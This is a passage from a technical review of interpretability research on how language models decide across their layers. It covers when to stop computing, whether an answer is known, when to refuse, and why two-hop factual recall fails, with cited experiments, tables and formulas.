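These models had learned to predict the next token from every layer, which is not how developers usually train language models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without this training. To decide when to exit, they used an oracle that compared each layer's token scores with the last layer's. They looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while losing at most about five percentage points of accuracy. Even so, the oracle skipped less than 1% of layers in Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 8B. The best result was for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where it skipped 7.3% of layers on a test of general knowledge and 4.5% on arithmetic problems.

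Wei and colleagues' results may not mean that newer models settle on a token only at the very end, because they read the intermediate states with the model's own unembedding matrix, which expects states from the last layer. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) found that this method hardly works halfway up a small Qwen model. At most 1.4% of the tokens it predicted were ones that the full model considered plausible. This rose to between 61% and 78% after he fitted a single matrix to translate the intermediate state into the form that the unembedding expects, so the information was largely there in a form that the unembedding could not read. A more complex translator with three times as many parameters raised the rate on unseen text only from 63.8% to 64.5%. Kaplan infers that the remaining gap is due to information missing at that depth rather than to the way it is read.

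He also measured how well different signals predict whether an early token is acceptable. Confidence calculated from the translated token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, while a linear classifier on the hidden state reached only 0.59 to 0.75. The change between adjacent layers was nearly useless, with a rank correlation between −0.12 and 0.11. A hidden state that has stopped changing is therefore poor evidence that the model has finished, which is consistent with the similarity score's poor results in the table above.

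A system can fail even with an AUROC of 0.85. Kaplan tested three models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 60 arithmetic word problems, and each solved all 60 when run in full. When the models could stop at half depth if their confidence exceeded 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. With a threshold of 0.85, they solved 11, 34 and 40. Yet in the model that solved 12, 87% of the early tokens were plausible under the full model, the highest share among seven kinds of text.

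Kaplan attributes the contrast to how few tokens carry the answer, only about five in a 200-token reply. Just before a digit, many digits are plausible to the full model, so a wrong one easily passes the test. Some of the damage also occurs because the system has to approximate the keys and values of the layers it skipped, and because later tokens build on each wrong one.

### What it is worth to know that the first pass was wrong

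Early exit reduces computation on easy tokens, and the same kind of decision can instead add computation on hard ones. *Think-at-Hard* (Fu, You and colleagues, 2025) uses looped transformers, which can run their layers again before emitting a token. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model based on Ouro, an existing looped design, the first pass predicted the next token correctly 73.1% of the time. The second pass corrected 8.7% of all predictions but turned another 2.1% from right to wrong, for a final accuracy of 79.7%.

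An oracle avoids the second kind of change by ordering another pass only when the first was wrong:

$$d_i = 1 + \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{x}_{i+1} \neq x_{i+1}\big]$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of passes, $\hat{x}_{i+1}$ is the first pass's top-ranked token, and $x_{i+1}$ is the correct one. The bracket equals 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they match. With this rule, accuracy rose to 81.8%. In this model, knowing which first predictions were right therefore recovered exactly the 2.1 points lost to unnecessary second passes.

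A real system does not have access to the correct token, so Fu and colleagues trained a small network, the decider, to imitate the oracle using hidden states from the shallow, middle and final layers of the pass just completed. On 100 mathematics problems, a standard 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 52 and a model that always ran twice solved 38. Fu and colleagues' model solved 54 with the decider and 80 with the oracle.

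The gap of 26 problems is an upper limit on what a better decider could add. Problem solving has no given text to supply the correct next token, so the oracle used the predictions of a 32-billion-parameter model instead. At every token, it indicated whether the small model's prediction matched that of this far more capable model. Sometimes this nearly reveals the answer. If the only likely tokens are a plus and a minus sign, ruling out the small model's first choice leaves only the other. The decider itself solved two more problems in 100 than the standard model, a difference well within chance on a test of this size.

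Larger tests show a clearer benefit. Across nine benchmarks, the method raised the average score from 29.9% to 32.9% at 0.6 billion parameters and from 47.5% to 51.3% at 1.7 billion, while running a second pass on only about 7% of tokens. The decider's choices account for only part of this gain. The larger model still scored 49.6% when the researchers forced it to stop after one pass, so training had evidently improved the first pass as well.

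The decider matched the oracle's decisions about 83% of the time. But in the Ouro experiments, the oracle used a second pass for only 12 to 19% of tokens, so a rule that never used one would have matched it at least 81% of the time.

The two oracles also supply different information. In the early-exit experiments, the missing signal was the last layer's prediction, which the model would have produced if it had kept running. The decider in *Think-at-Hard* already receives the last layer's state from the first pass, but it has no signal for whether the prediction is correct, and that information may not be present in any layer. A connection from deep to shallow layers could deliver the last layer's prediction but could not create information about its correctness.

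### Computing several candidates and choosing late

A model can sometimes avoid an early decision altogether. Its shallow layers compute several candidate results in parallel, and a deep layer selects among them once the late signal is available:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \sum_{c=1}^{m} g_c(s)\, v_c$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the vectors for the candidates, $s$ is the late signal, and $g_c(s)$ is close to 1 for the candidate that fits it and close to 0 for the rest. For the first word of a reply, the candidates might be just "One" and "I". No information has to travel from deep to shallow layers.

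Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for competition of this kind in 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. For questions such as the capital of Illinois, they compared the probabilities of the correct answer (Springfield) and a tempting wrong one (Chicago) at every layer. In OLMo 2 13B, a mid-sized model, the tempting city was on average more probable in the middle layers and the correct one in the later layers. The wrong city was more probable throughout GPT-2, and the correct one was more probable throughout the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. For most kinds of question they tried, models took more layers to settle on the correct answer when a tempting alternative existed.

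Like Wei and colleagues, they read the intermediate layers through the final unembedding, but a trained translator gave similar results in the models that had one. The experiment shows that late layers can overturn a preference that was readable earlier, but the model may not have worked out both answers separately, since the correct one might have emerged only in the later layers.

Computing candidates in parallel uses up a model's width, because each one occupies part of the residual stream until the model makes its selection, and needs its own share of attention heads and feed-forward neurons. If every candidate required 64 numbers to itself, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would hold 64 of them, with no room for anything else. Candidates can share the same numbers, but then they interfere with each other. If each is a single random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, any two overlap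 by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, so reading one among $m$ equally strong candidates picks up noise of about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its strength. For 64 candidates in 4,096 dimensions this is an eighth, and for 1,024 candidates it is a half. Attention has a similar problem. A head that splits its weight evenly between ten positions returns a blend with a tenth of each value, and later layers can recover the parts only if the values point in sufficiently different directions.

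The model can therefore carry a few candidates and select among them late, which works well if each candidate is complete in itself. Late selection fails when one choice determines what the model must compute next. If each of $t$ successive steps has $b$ options, and the signal that decides between them arrives only after the last step, the model has to carry $b^t$ candidates. Five options at each of four steps make 625 candidates, each with its own chain of intermediate results. Beyond a few such steps, the model has to either commit early, using whatever the shallow layers can predict about the signal, or write something down and continue at the next token.

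## Judging whether an answer is known before recalling it

When a fact comes several words into a reply, the model has to use what its layers can compute about the question to decide whether to attempt an answer.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, measured how much that is. They put open-ended questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then let the model answer, marked the answers, and averaged the saved states separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong. The difference between these averages is a direction, and a new question's position along it serves as a score:

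$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state for the new question and $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. This probe is among the simplest, and it worked well with only 160 example questions.

The researchers fitted the direction on TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other question sets. They compared it with the confidence each model stated when asked, and with a classifier given only an embedding of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

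| Questions | Direction in the hidden state | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
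| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

In every model, the direction predicted success better than stated confidence did on all four sets of factual questions. But the direction fitted on trivia failed on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps to solve, classifying only half of them correctly. A direction fitted on GSM8K itself classified about two thirds correctly, so some signal does exist there. The models seem to represent their chances of solving word problems along a different direction from their chances of answering trivia.

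The signal also appears fairly early in the network. Shallow layers predicted poorly, and accuracy levelled off around the middle. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, which leaves about half the layers to use the signal before the model outputs its first word. But in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer was 76 of 80.

To decide when to decline, a model needs a cut-off as well as a good ranking. In Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked city questions with an AUROC of 0.84, but with a cut-off chosen on trivia it classified only 50% of them correctly. When the researchers fitted both the direction and the cut-off on city questions, accuracy was 77%. A model that had learned to decline trivia questions below some score could therefore decline far too many or far too few city questions.

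Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt demanded an answer in a fixed format, and the questions that drew this reply scored lowest. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction also captures confidence. Part of the pattern results from their counting "I don't know" as a wrong answer when fitting the direction, but these questions also scored lower than those the models tried to answer and got wrong.

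### When the answer comes after long reasoning

The more a model works out in writing, the less its state before writing can tell about the result. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on the last tokens of the prompt to predict success on mathematics and programming problems. One of their models, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, has three settings for how long it reasons. On three sets of mathematics problems, where success meant that the most common of five answers was right, the results were:

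| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The neural network's 0.76 at the highest setting suggests that some of the information that seemed lost is still present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The neural network had no such advantage on a harder test, in which the probes ranked competition problems by the share of attempts that succeeded. As reasoning lengthened, the linear probe's rank correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and the neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

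Some decline is to be expected, because whether a long solution succeeds depends partly on which tokens the sampling routine draws. The decline may also occur because a model that solves 92% of the problems leaves few failures for a probe to learn from, and those failures may have less in common. It isn't clear from the figures how much each cause contributes.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

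These probes read what a model already represents. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what a model can learn to represent in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated percentages barely correlated with their actual accuracy ($r = 0.04$). After training, a linear readout from the last layer reached $r = 0.73$ on topics kept out of the training data. Some of this rise may come from switching from a stated percentage to a trained readout.

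The models had learned something other than what the higher figure suggests. Yax and colleagues compared the estimates with output consistency, a measure of how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not it is the correct one:

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability distribution over the $M$ options and $H$ is its entropy. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally likely. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

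On medical questions, the trained estimates of Qwen3.5 9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the estimates correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test used easy multiplications, and the training data included easy additions and harder multiplications, so training provided plenty of evidence about the model's performance on nearly identical problems. On science and medical questions, the estimates of the models trained on arithmetic again correlated more closely with consistency than with accuracy.

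They propose that the models learned two ways of estimating their accuracy. The models learned which kinds of question they tend to get right, which helps only with similar questions. For other questions, they relied on how settled their answer was, but this can't detect mistakes that a model makes consistently.

The last layer determines the answer probabilities, so a readout there might pick up consistency simply because it is next to the output. To check this, the researchers repeated the training with the readout at the middle of the network, doubling the rank of the trainable adapters to keep the number of trained parameters the same. The estimates' correlation with accuracy dropped from 0.73 to 0.55. On science and medicine, the estimates followed consistency as closely as before, relative to accuracy. On arithmetic, they had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but that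 difference shrank from 0.27 to 0.02.

Halfway through its layers, the network can already estimate how settled an answer will be, but it needs deeper layers to identify which sums it gets right. This is a measured example of a signal that appears late in the network. However, a readout at the middle has only half as many layers to compute with, so adding layers before that point might close the gap. The training also altered the network so much that it could no longer answer questions. The experiment therefore shows what the layers of such a network can learn to compute about the original model, but it is weaker evidence of what the original model has available when it answers.

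### Difficulty as a rival explanation

Someone with no access to a model's hidden states can still predict that it will struggle to recall an obscure wrestler's birth year. A probe might likewise be detecting how hard a question is in general, rather than anything specific to the model.

*No Answer Needed* tested whether a direction in a model's hidden states predicts its correctness better than a classifier that sees only the question's text. The results were mixed. On trivia, which the text-only classifier was trained on, it beat the direction in five of the six models, and a more powerful text-only classifier beat the direction in all six. The direction did better on other factual questions and on arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that the hidden states hold information about the model's competence that the text lacks. That may be right, but the text-only classifiers may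 simply have learned shortcuts that work only for trivia. A direction that tracked general question difficulty, in a way that transferred better to other kinds of questions, would produce much the same results.

Lugoloobi and colleagues could separate difficulty for humans from difficulty for the model more directly, because their competition problems had difficulty scores based on students' results. Their probes recovered human difficulty much better than the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B, however, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did. The hidden states evidently contain both kinds of information, but human difficulty is easier for a probe to recover. Surface features can also predict success better than a probe does. For one small Qwen model,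 question length had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe.

Kazei (2026) applied the strictest control in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. He wrote 784 questions, some about obscure facts that were probably in the training data but that a small model would likely miss. He compared each probe with the best of four predictors that had no access to the hidden state, one of which was given the difficulty category he had assigned to the question. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correct answers was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these predictors, a difference within the noise.

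Other models gave a different result. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the margin was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 5.8, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei suggests that training does. One stage of Meta's training taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and no such stage appears in the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma. If that is the cause, a model represents its own chances of success largely to the extent that its training makes this useful.

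Another way to rule out difficulty is to change the model and keep the questions fixed. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked twelve models about 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and about 240 invented ones. A probe at the last token of the prompt scored how familiar each name was. In models with extra training on Polish text, this score rose with the number of views of the entity's Polish Wikipedia page, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In models without that training, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised it from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral NeMo, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1 8B. The questions stayed the same, so their wording cannot account for the change.

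But that result is about familiarity, which is different from having the answer. In two of the models, familiarity helped predict errors even after Brzezinka controlled for popularity and subject. On average, however, methods that examined a finished answer predicted errors better than any signal available before answering.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model may have internal information about how likely it is to answer correctly and still base its first word on something else. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the Karpathy example, examined what the model uses to choose that word. The researchers trained a substitute network with units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept, and traced how strongly the features raise or lower one another's activity on a given prompt.

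They found that the model declines to answer by default. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the reply towards an apology. When a name appears, generic features for names activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen "can't answer". If the model recognises the name, features for that person activate "known answer" features, which suppress both "unknown name" and "can't answer". Other parts of the network, which have been computing an answer in parallel, then determine the reply.

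When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name and writes "Basketball". It does not recognise the name Michael Batkin, so nothing suppresses its default response and it writes an apology. This default comes from training for the assistant role. Without the chat format, the model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

To check the account, they changed the activity of the "known answer" features by hand:

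| Question | Normal reply | Change to "known answer" features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Activated | A sport, apparently chosen at random |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Activated | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper by other people | Strongly suppressed | Refusal |

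In the Karpathy case, several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The name "Karpathy" is familiar enough to switch off part of the default refusal, and the model then names a famous paper from his field. No part of the mechanism that the researchers traced depends on whether the model has found a paper he wrote.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question should have produced a refusal, but did not. Most of the interventions had an interesting effect only at strengths well above the features' normal activity, so the researchers suspected that they had found only part of the mechanism. They presented their explanation of the Karpathy reply as a possibility, and left open whether the features reflect some deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess from the names in the question.

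### Recognition in layer 9, recall in layers 18 and 20

*Do I Know This Entity?* had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models in 2024, and its results show how recognition and recall are arranged across the models' layers. The researchers counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model gave at least two facts about it correctly, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features active at the last token of the name for one group but not the other. The best of these features worked for all four types of entity. For instance, one was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

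In Gemma 2 2B, such features separated known from unknown entities best from around layer 9. The attention heads that retrieve facts about the entity and carry them to the end of the prompt are in later layers, with two of the most important in layers 18 and 20. These heads attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature for a known entity reduced this attention, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. So recognition comes first and influences how much the model retrieves. Under the dependency rule, the outcome of retrieval in layer 18 cannot revise the recognition signal in layer 9 during the same pass.

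The features also affect whether the model refuses. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as large as the hidden states, so the caution about strong interventions applies here too.

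The researchers had found these features using Gemma before it was trained as an assistant. That training seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to refusal, though it may not do so in every model. Of the models Brzezinka tested, only Gemma-4-12B declined questions on its own. Qwen3-14B showed monitoring without control, in the terms used earlier. It also separated real from invented names internally, but it answered confidently and was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of the entities.

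In Gemma-4-12B, adding a familiarity direction at a single layer raised the share of refusals for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the share for unknown entities from 73% to zero. Something besides familiarity must also affect the decision between the middle of the network and the end. Among unfamiliar athletes, the mid-depth familiarity score barely predicted which questions the model would decline (AUROC of about 0.6), but late-layer states predicted this well.

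Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B, unlike Claude, attempts an answer unless something stops it. In his tests it refused only questions about events after its training data ended, usually opening with "As of my knowledge cutoff". He looked for an internal feature that marks invented answers and found none, which fits the idea that this model makes things up by default when a fact is missing. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly.

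His interventions also show that a first word can constrain the rest of a reply less than the Karpathy example suggests. He took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and pushed its final hidden state towards refusal. With a strong enough push, every reply opened with the wording of a refusal, but only 30% were refusals and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state led to refusals at about the same rate. An opening such as "As of 2024" can lead into either a refusal or an answer, whereas "One notable paper" leaves much less room for a refusal.

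### A late correction that is too weak

If models decide by familiarity too early, the deeper layers could still correct the first word before the pass ends. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this stage of the decision in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with ones that nobody could answer, because the answer does not exist or the accompanying text leaves it out. For each question they took the highest score among words that could open an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that could open a refusal. Since the residual stream is a sum, this margin is one as well:

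$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{refuse}} = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the contribution of one attention head or feed-forward part, and $\kappa$ is the part that comes from none of them. A positive $\Delta$ favours answering. Its sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. $\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models clearly contained information about the difference. Even so, they favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

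The components that pushed towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that pushed towards refusing in later ones, where they were often too weak to reverse the balance. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which the refusal signal arises "too late", but the late components failed because their contributions were too small, not because of their position. The model adds up the contributions from all layers before it chooses a word, so a contribution from layer 30 counts as much as an equal one from layer 5.

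The researchers' remedy supports this reading. They trained a small classifier on the outputs of the relevant components, and its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the model's own margin, with far fewer needless refusals. The pass therefore already contained the information, but the model gave it the wrong weight. Better training might correct that without any connection from deep layers to shallow ones. If a signal that the question had no answer would have changed what the earlier layers computed, its lateness would matter, but this experiment does not test that.

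### One hundred questions

How much a model loses by relying on familiarity depends on how often it recognises a subject without knowing the answer, or knows the answer without recognising the subject. For example, a model might be asked 100 questions, each about a named person. It recognises 60 of the names and would answer 45 of those questions correctly. It does not recognise the other 40 but would still answer 10 of those questions correctly, perhaps because the wording reveals the answer. So it knows 55 answers and lacks 45.

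| Rule for answering | Right answers | Wrong answers | Needless refusals | Justified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 55 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer if the name is familiar | 45 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Answer if the name is very familiar | 33 | 7 | 22 | 38 |
| Answer if recall succeeded, perfect check | 55 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Answer if recall succeeded, imperfect check | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 |

The familiarity rule cuts wrong answers from 45 to 15, which explains why a model might learn it in training. Its AUROC in this example is 0.74, within the range that the simple probe reached on trivia. In all 15 remaining wrong answers, the name is familiar but the fact is missing, as in the Karpathy case.

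A stricter familiarity cut-off does not solve this. In the third row, the model also declines the questions about the 20 least familiar of the names it recognises, although it could have answered 12 of them correctly. This avoids 8 wrong answers but adds 12 needless refusals. Moving the cut-off on the same signal can only exchange one kind of error for the other, while a signal that depends on recall can reduce both.

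A check on recall would also make mistakes. In the last row, recall produces a wrong answer with full confidence for 5 of the 45 questions that the model can't answer, like the consistent errors that Yax and colleagues found. For another 5 questions, it produces the right answer so weakly that the model declines to answer. The total of 10 errors is still well below the 25 made under the first familiarity rule. This advantage could shrink with different numbers, and it would disappear if familiar names always came with known facts.

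Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models on questions about entities and sorted the replies into matches with a reference description, hallucinations and refusals. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the description for 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. The models were not made to attempt the questions they declined, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the refusals were needless.

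### The feeling of knowing

The feeling of knowing that Nelson and Narens described is a human judgement of this kind. The psychologist Lynne Reder argued that it depends on how familiar the question's terms are, so familiar terms can mislead people as well.

People, however, can revise this judgement during the search that follows. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025), which turns Nelson and Narens's theory into step-by-step algorithms but does not test them, describes a 2024 model by Callaway and colleagues that treats recall as a gradual build-up of evidence. In that model, people use the feeling of knowing to stop searches that are unlikely to succeed and continue promising ones.

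In Gemma 2 2B, the closest thing to such a search is the retrieval in layers 18 and 20. Later layers could use the result to change the first word of the reply if the retrieval happens at the position where the model chooses that word. It has to happen there for a one-word answer such as "Basketball". For a paper title that comes five words into the reply, the model would have to retrieve the title before it needs to write it. Models can do this kind of early retrieval in some settings. The same Anthropic study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhymes before it begins a line of verse. In the Karpathy example, the researchers found no sign that the model had retrieved a title before it wrote "One".

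## Intermediate facts that are computed too late to be used

The Karpathy case therefore cannot show whether a late signal caused the mistake. Two-step factual questions give a more direct test. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to work out who performed the song before it can look up his wife:

$$\text{Imagine} \xrightarrow{\ \text{performer}\ } \text{John Lennon} \xrightarrow{\ \text{spouse}\ } \text{Yoko Ono}$$

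Researchers call each lookup a hop and the intermediate result, here John Lennon, the bridge entity. Suppose a 32-layer model doesn't compute "John Lennon" until layer 20 but stores the fact about his wife in layers 10 to 15. Under the dependency rule, those layers cannot use the bridge entity during that pass, so the model may fail even though it stores both facts.

These questions test recall of facts, such as that John Lennon performed "Imagine", rather than self-monitoring. A model could fail all of them and still have a good estimate of its chances of answering correctly. The questions are useful because researchers know exactly which intermediate result the model needs and can look for it layer by layer.

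### Locating the bridge entity

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and studied six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They first removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may simply associate her with the song. (Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, instead exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.) For each model, Biran and colleagues then compared the questions it answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly when asked separately.

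They used a technique called Patchscopes to find out what a hidden state represents. They took an unrelated prompt that gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ended with a dummy word, and they put the copied state in that word's place. The model continued the pattern by describing whatever the copied state stood for. If it named John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present in that state. They repeated this for every layer, both at the end of the word "Imagine" and at the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer.

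The bridge entity was readable at "Imagine" in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The answer became readable at the last token some layers later. Three checks, including blocking attention between the two positions, gave evidence that information moved from the first to the second, usually in the middle layers. So the models seem to identify Lennon in the early layers, move that information to the last token, and retrieve his wife's name there in the remaining layers.

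If late arrival causes the failures, the bridge entity should appear in deeper layers on the failed questions. On average it did so in four of the six models:

| Model | Number of layers | Mean layer where the bridge first appears, correct answers | Same, failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
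| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Only Llama 3 8B shows a large delay for its size, and the averages leave out all the questions on which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues also observed that in five models, information tended to leave "Imagine" earlier on failed questions, perhaps before the bridge entity was ready. However, their test used a looser criterion for failed questions, which could make the transfer look earlier than it was. For correctly answered questions, they counted information as having moved only if blocking attention made the answer wrong, but for failed questions, any change in the output was enough.

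### Back-patching

To test whether the failures come from the bridge entity's position in the network, Biran and colleagues devised an intervention called back-patching:

1. Run the question through the model and save the hidden state at one position after a deep layer $\ell_s$.
2. Run the same question again, as far as a shallower layer $\ell_t$.
3. Replace the hidden state at the same position with the saved one, so that $\tilde h_i^{\ell_t} = h_i^{\ell_s}$ with $\ell_t < \ell_s$.
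4. Let the pass continue from there and read the model's answer.

With $\ell_s = 20$ and $\ell_t = 8$, the saved state goes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. This makes whatever the first 20 layers computed about the question available to layer 9. The method requires no training, and the researchers don't need to know the bridge entity.

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and on which of the two positions received the patch. In Llama 3 70B, the largest model, it corrected 57 to 58% at either position.

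However, these figures count a question as corrected if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs (32 × 31 / 2), and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each of 496 patches had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of questions would count as corrected. The true chance is unknown, and patches between neighbouring layers surely give similar results, so the calculation only illustrates how easy the criterion is to meet. It is also unsurprising that back-patching "kept" 100% of the answers that were already correct, since one harmless pair per question was enough.

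The result shows that many failures are not due to missing knowledge, because the model's own weights could produce the right answer from a state the model had computed. Chance probably doesn't explain all the successes. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, a pattern that random disturbance would not obviously produce.

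But a permanent connection from one deep layer to one shallow layer would not necessarily correct 66% of such errors. To estimate how many it would correct, researchers would have to choose the pair of layers on one set of questions and test it on another. Biran and colleagues left the choice of layers to future work and did not present back-patching as a practical method.

A successful patch also doesn't prove that the bridge entity had arrived too late. The patch gives the state more layers of processing as well as access to knowledge in earlier layers, and either could help. Patches at "Imagine" worked best when the saved state came from a lower layer, so some of them may have worked by giving the model a second chance to identify Lennon rather than by making his identity available sooner. Pythia 6.9B had the highest success rate, 66%, even though the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier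 on its failed questions than on its correct ones.

### Too late or too weak

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Layer-Order Inversion* that models work through the hops in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on two-, three- and four-hop questions that the models had answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity appeared at the question's subject at layer 5.6. A model that needed each result to compute the next could not produce them in this order.

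The inversion was common in individual questions too. Where both entities were readable, the answer became readable before the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues' statement that two-hop questions show no inversion is true only of the averages. The lack of inversion in the averages explains how earlier research on two-hop questions could find the bridge entity before the answer.

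The evidence has weaknesses. In GPT-J, the answer came, on average, after the first bridge entity at every number of hops. Patchscopes also produces noise in shallow layers, such as the name of a common country, which may match the right answer by chance. Filtering out descriptions unrelated to the question shrank the gap in Llama 3 8B from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with another.

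They propose that shallow feed-forward layers recall many related facts at once, some more strongly than others, and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them. The model can reach an answer by several routes:

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx w_{\text{chain}}\; p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n + w_{\text{direct}}\; q + \cdots$$

$w_{\text{chain}}$ and $w_{\text{direct}}$ are the probabilities that the model takes the chain route and the direct route, $p_i$ is the probability that hop $i$ leads to the right entity if the previous hop did, and $q$ is the probability that the direct route yields the answer. The chain route goes through every bridge entity, while the direct route goes from the wording as a whole to a plausible answer. On this account, models fail because they recall the later facts too weakly, and back-patching works because it strengthens this recall in the shallow layers. Liu and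 colleagues argue for this explanation of back-patching but did not test it.
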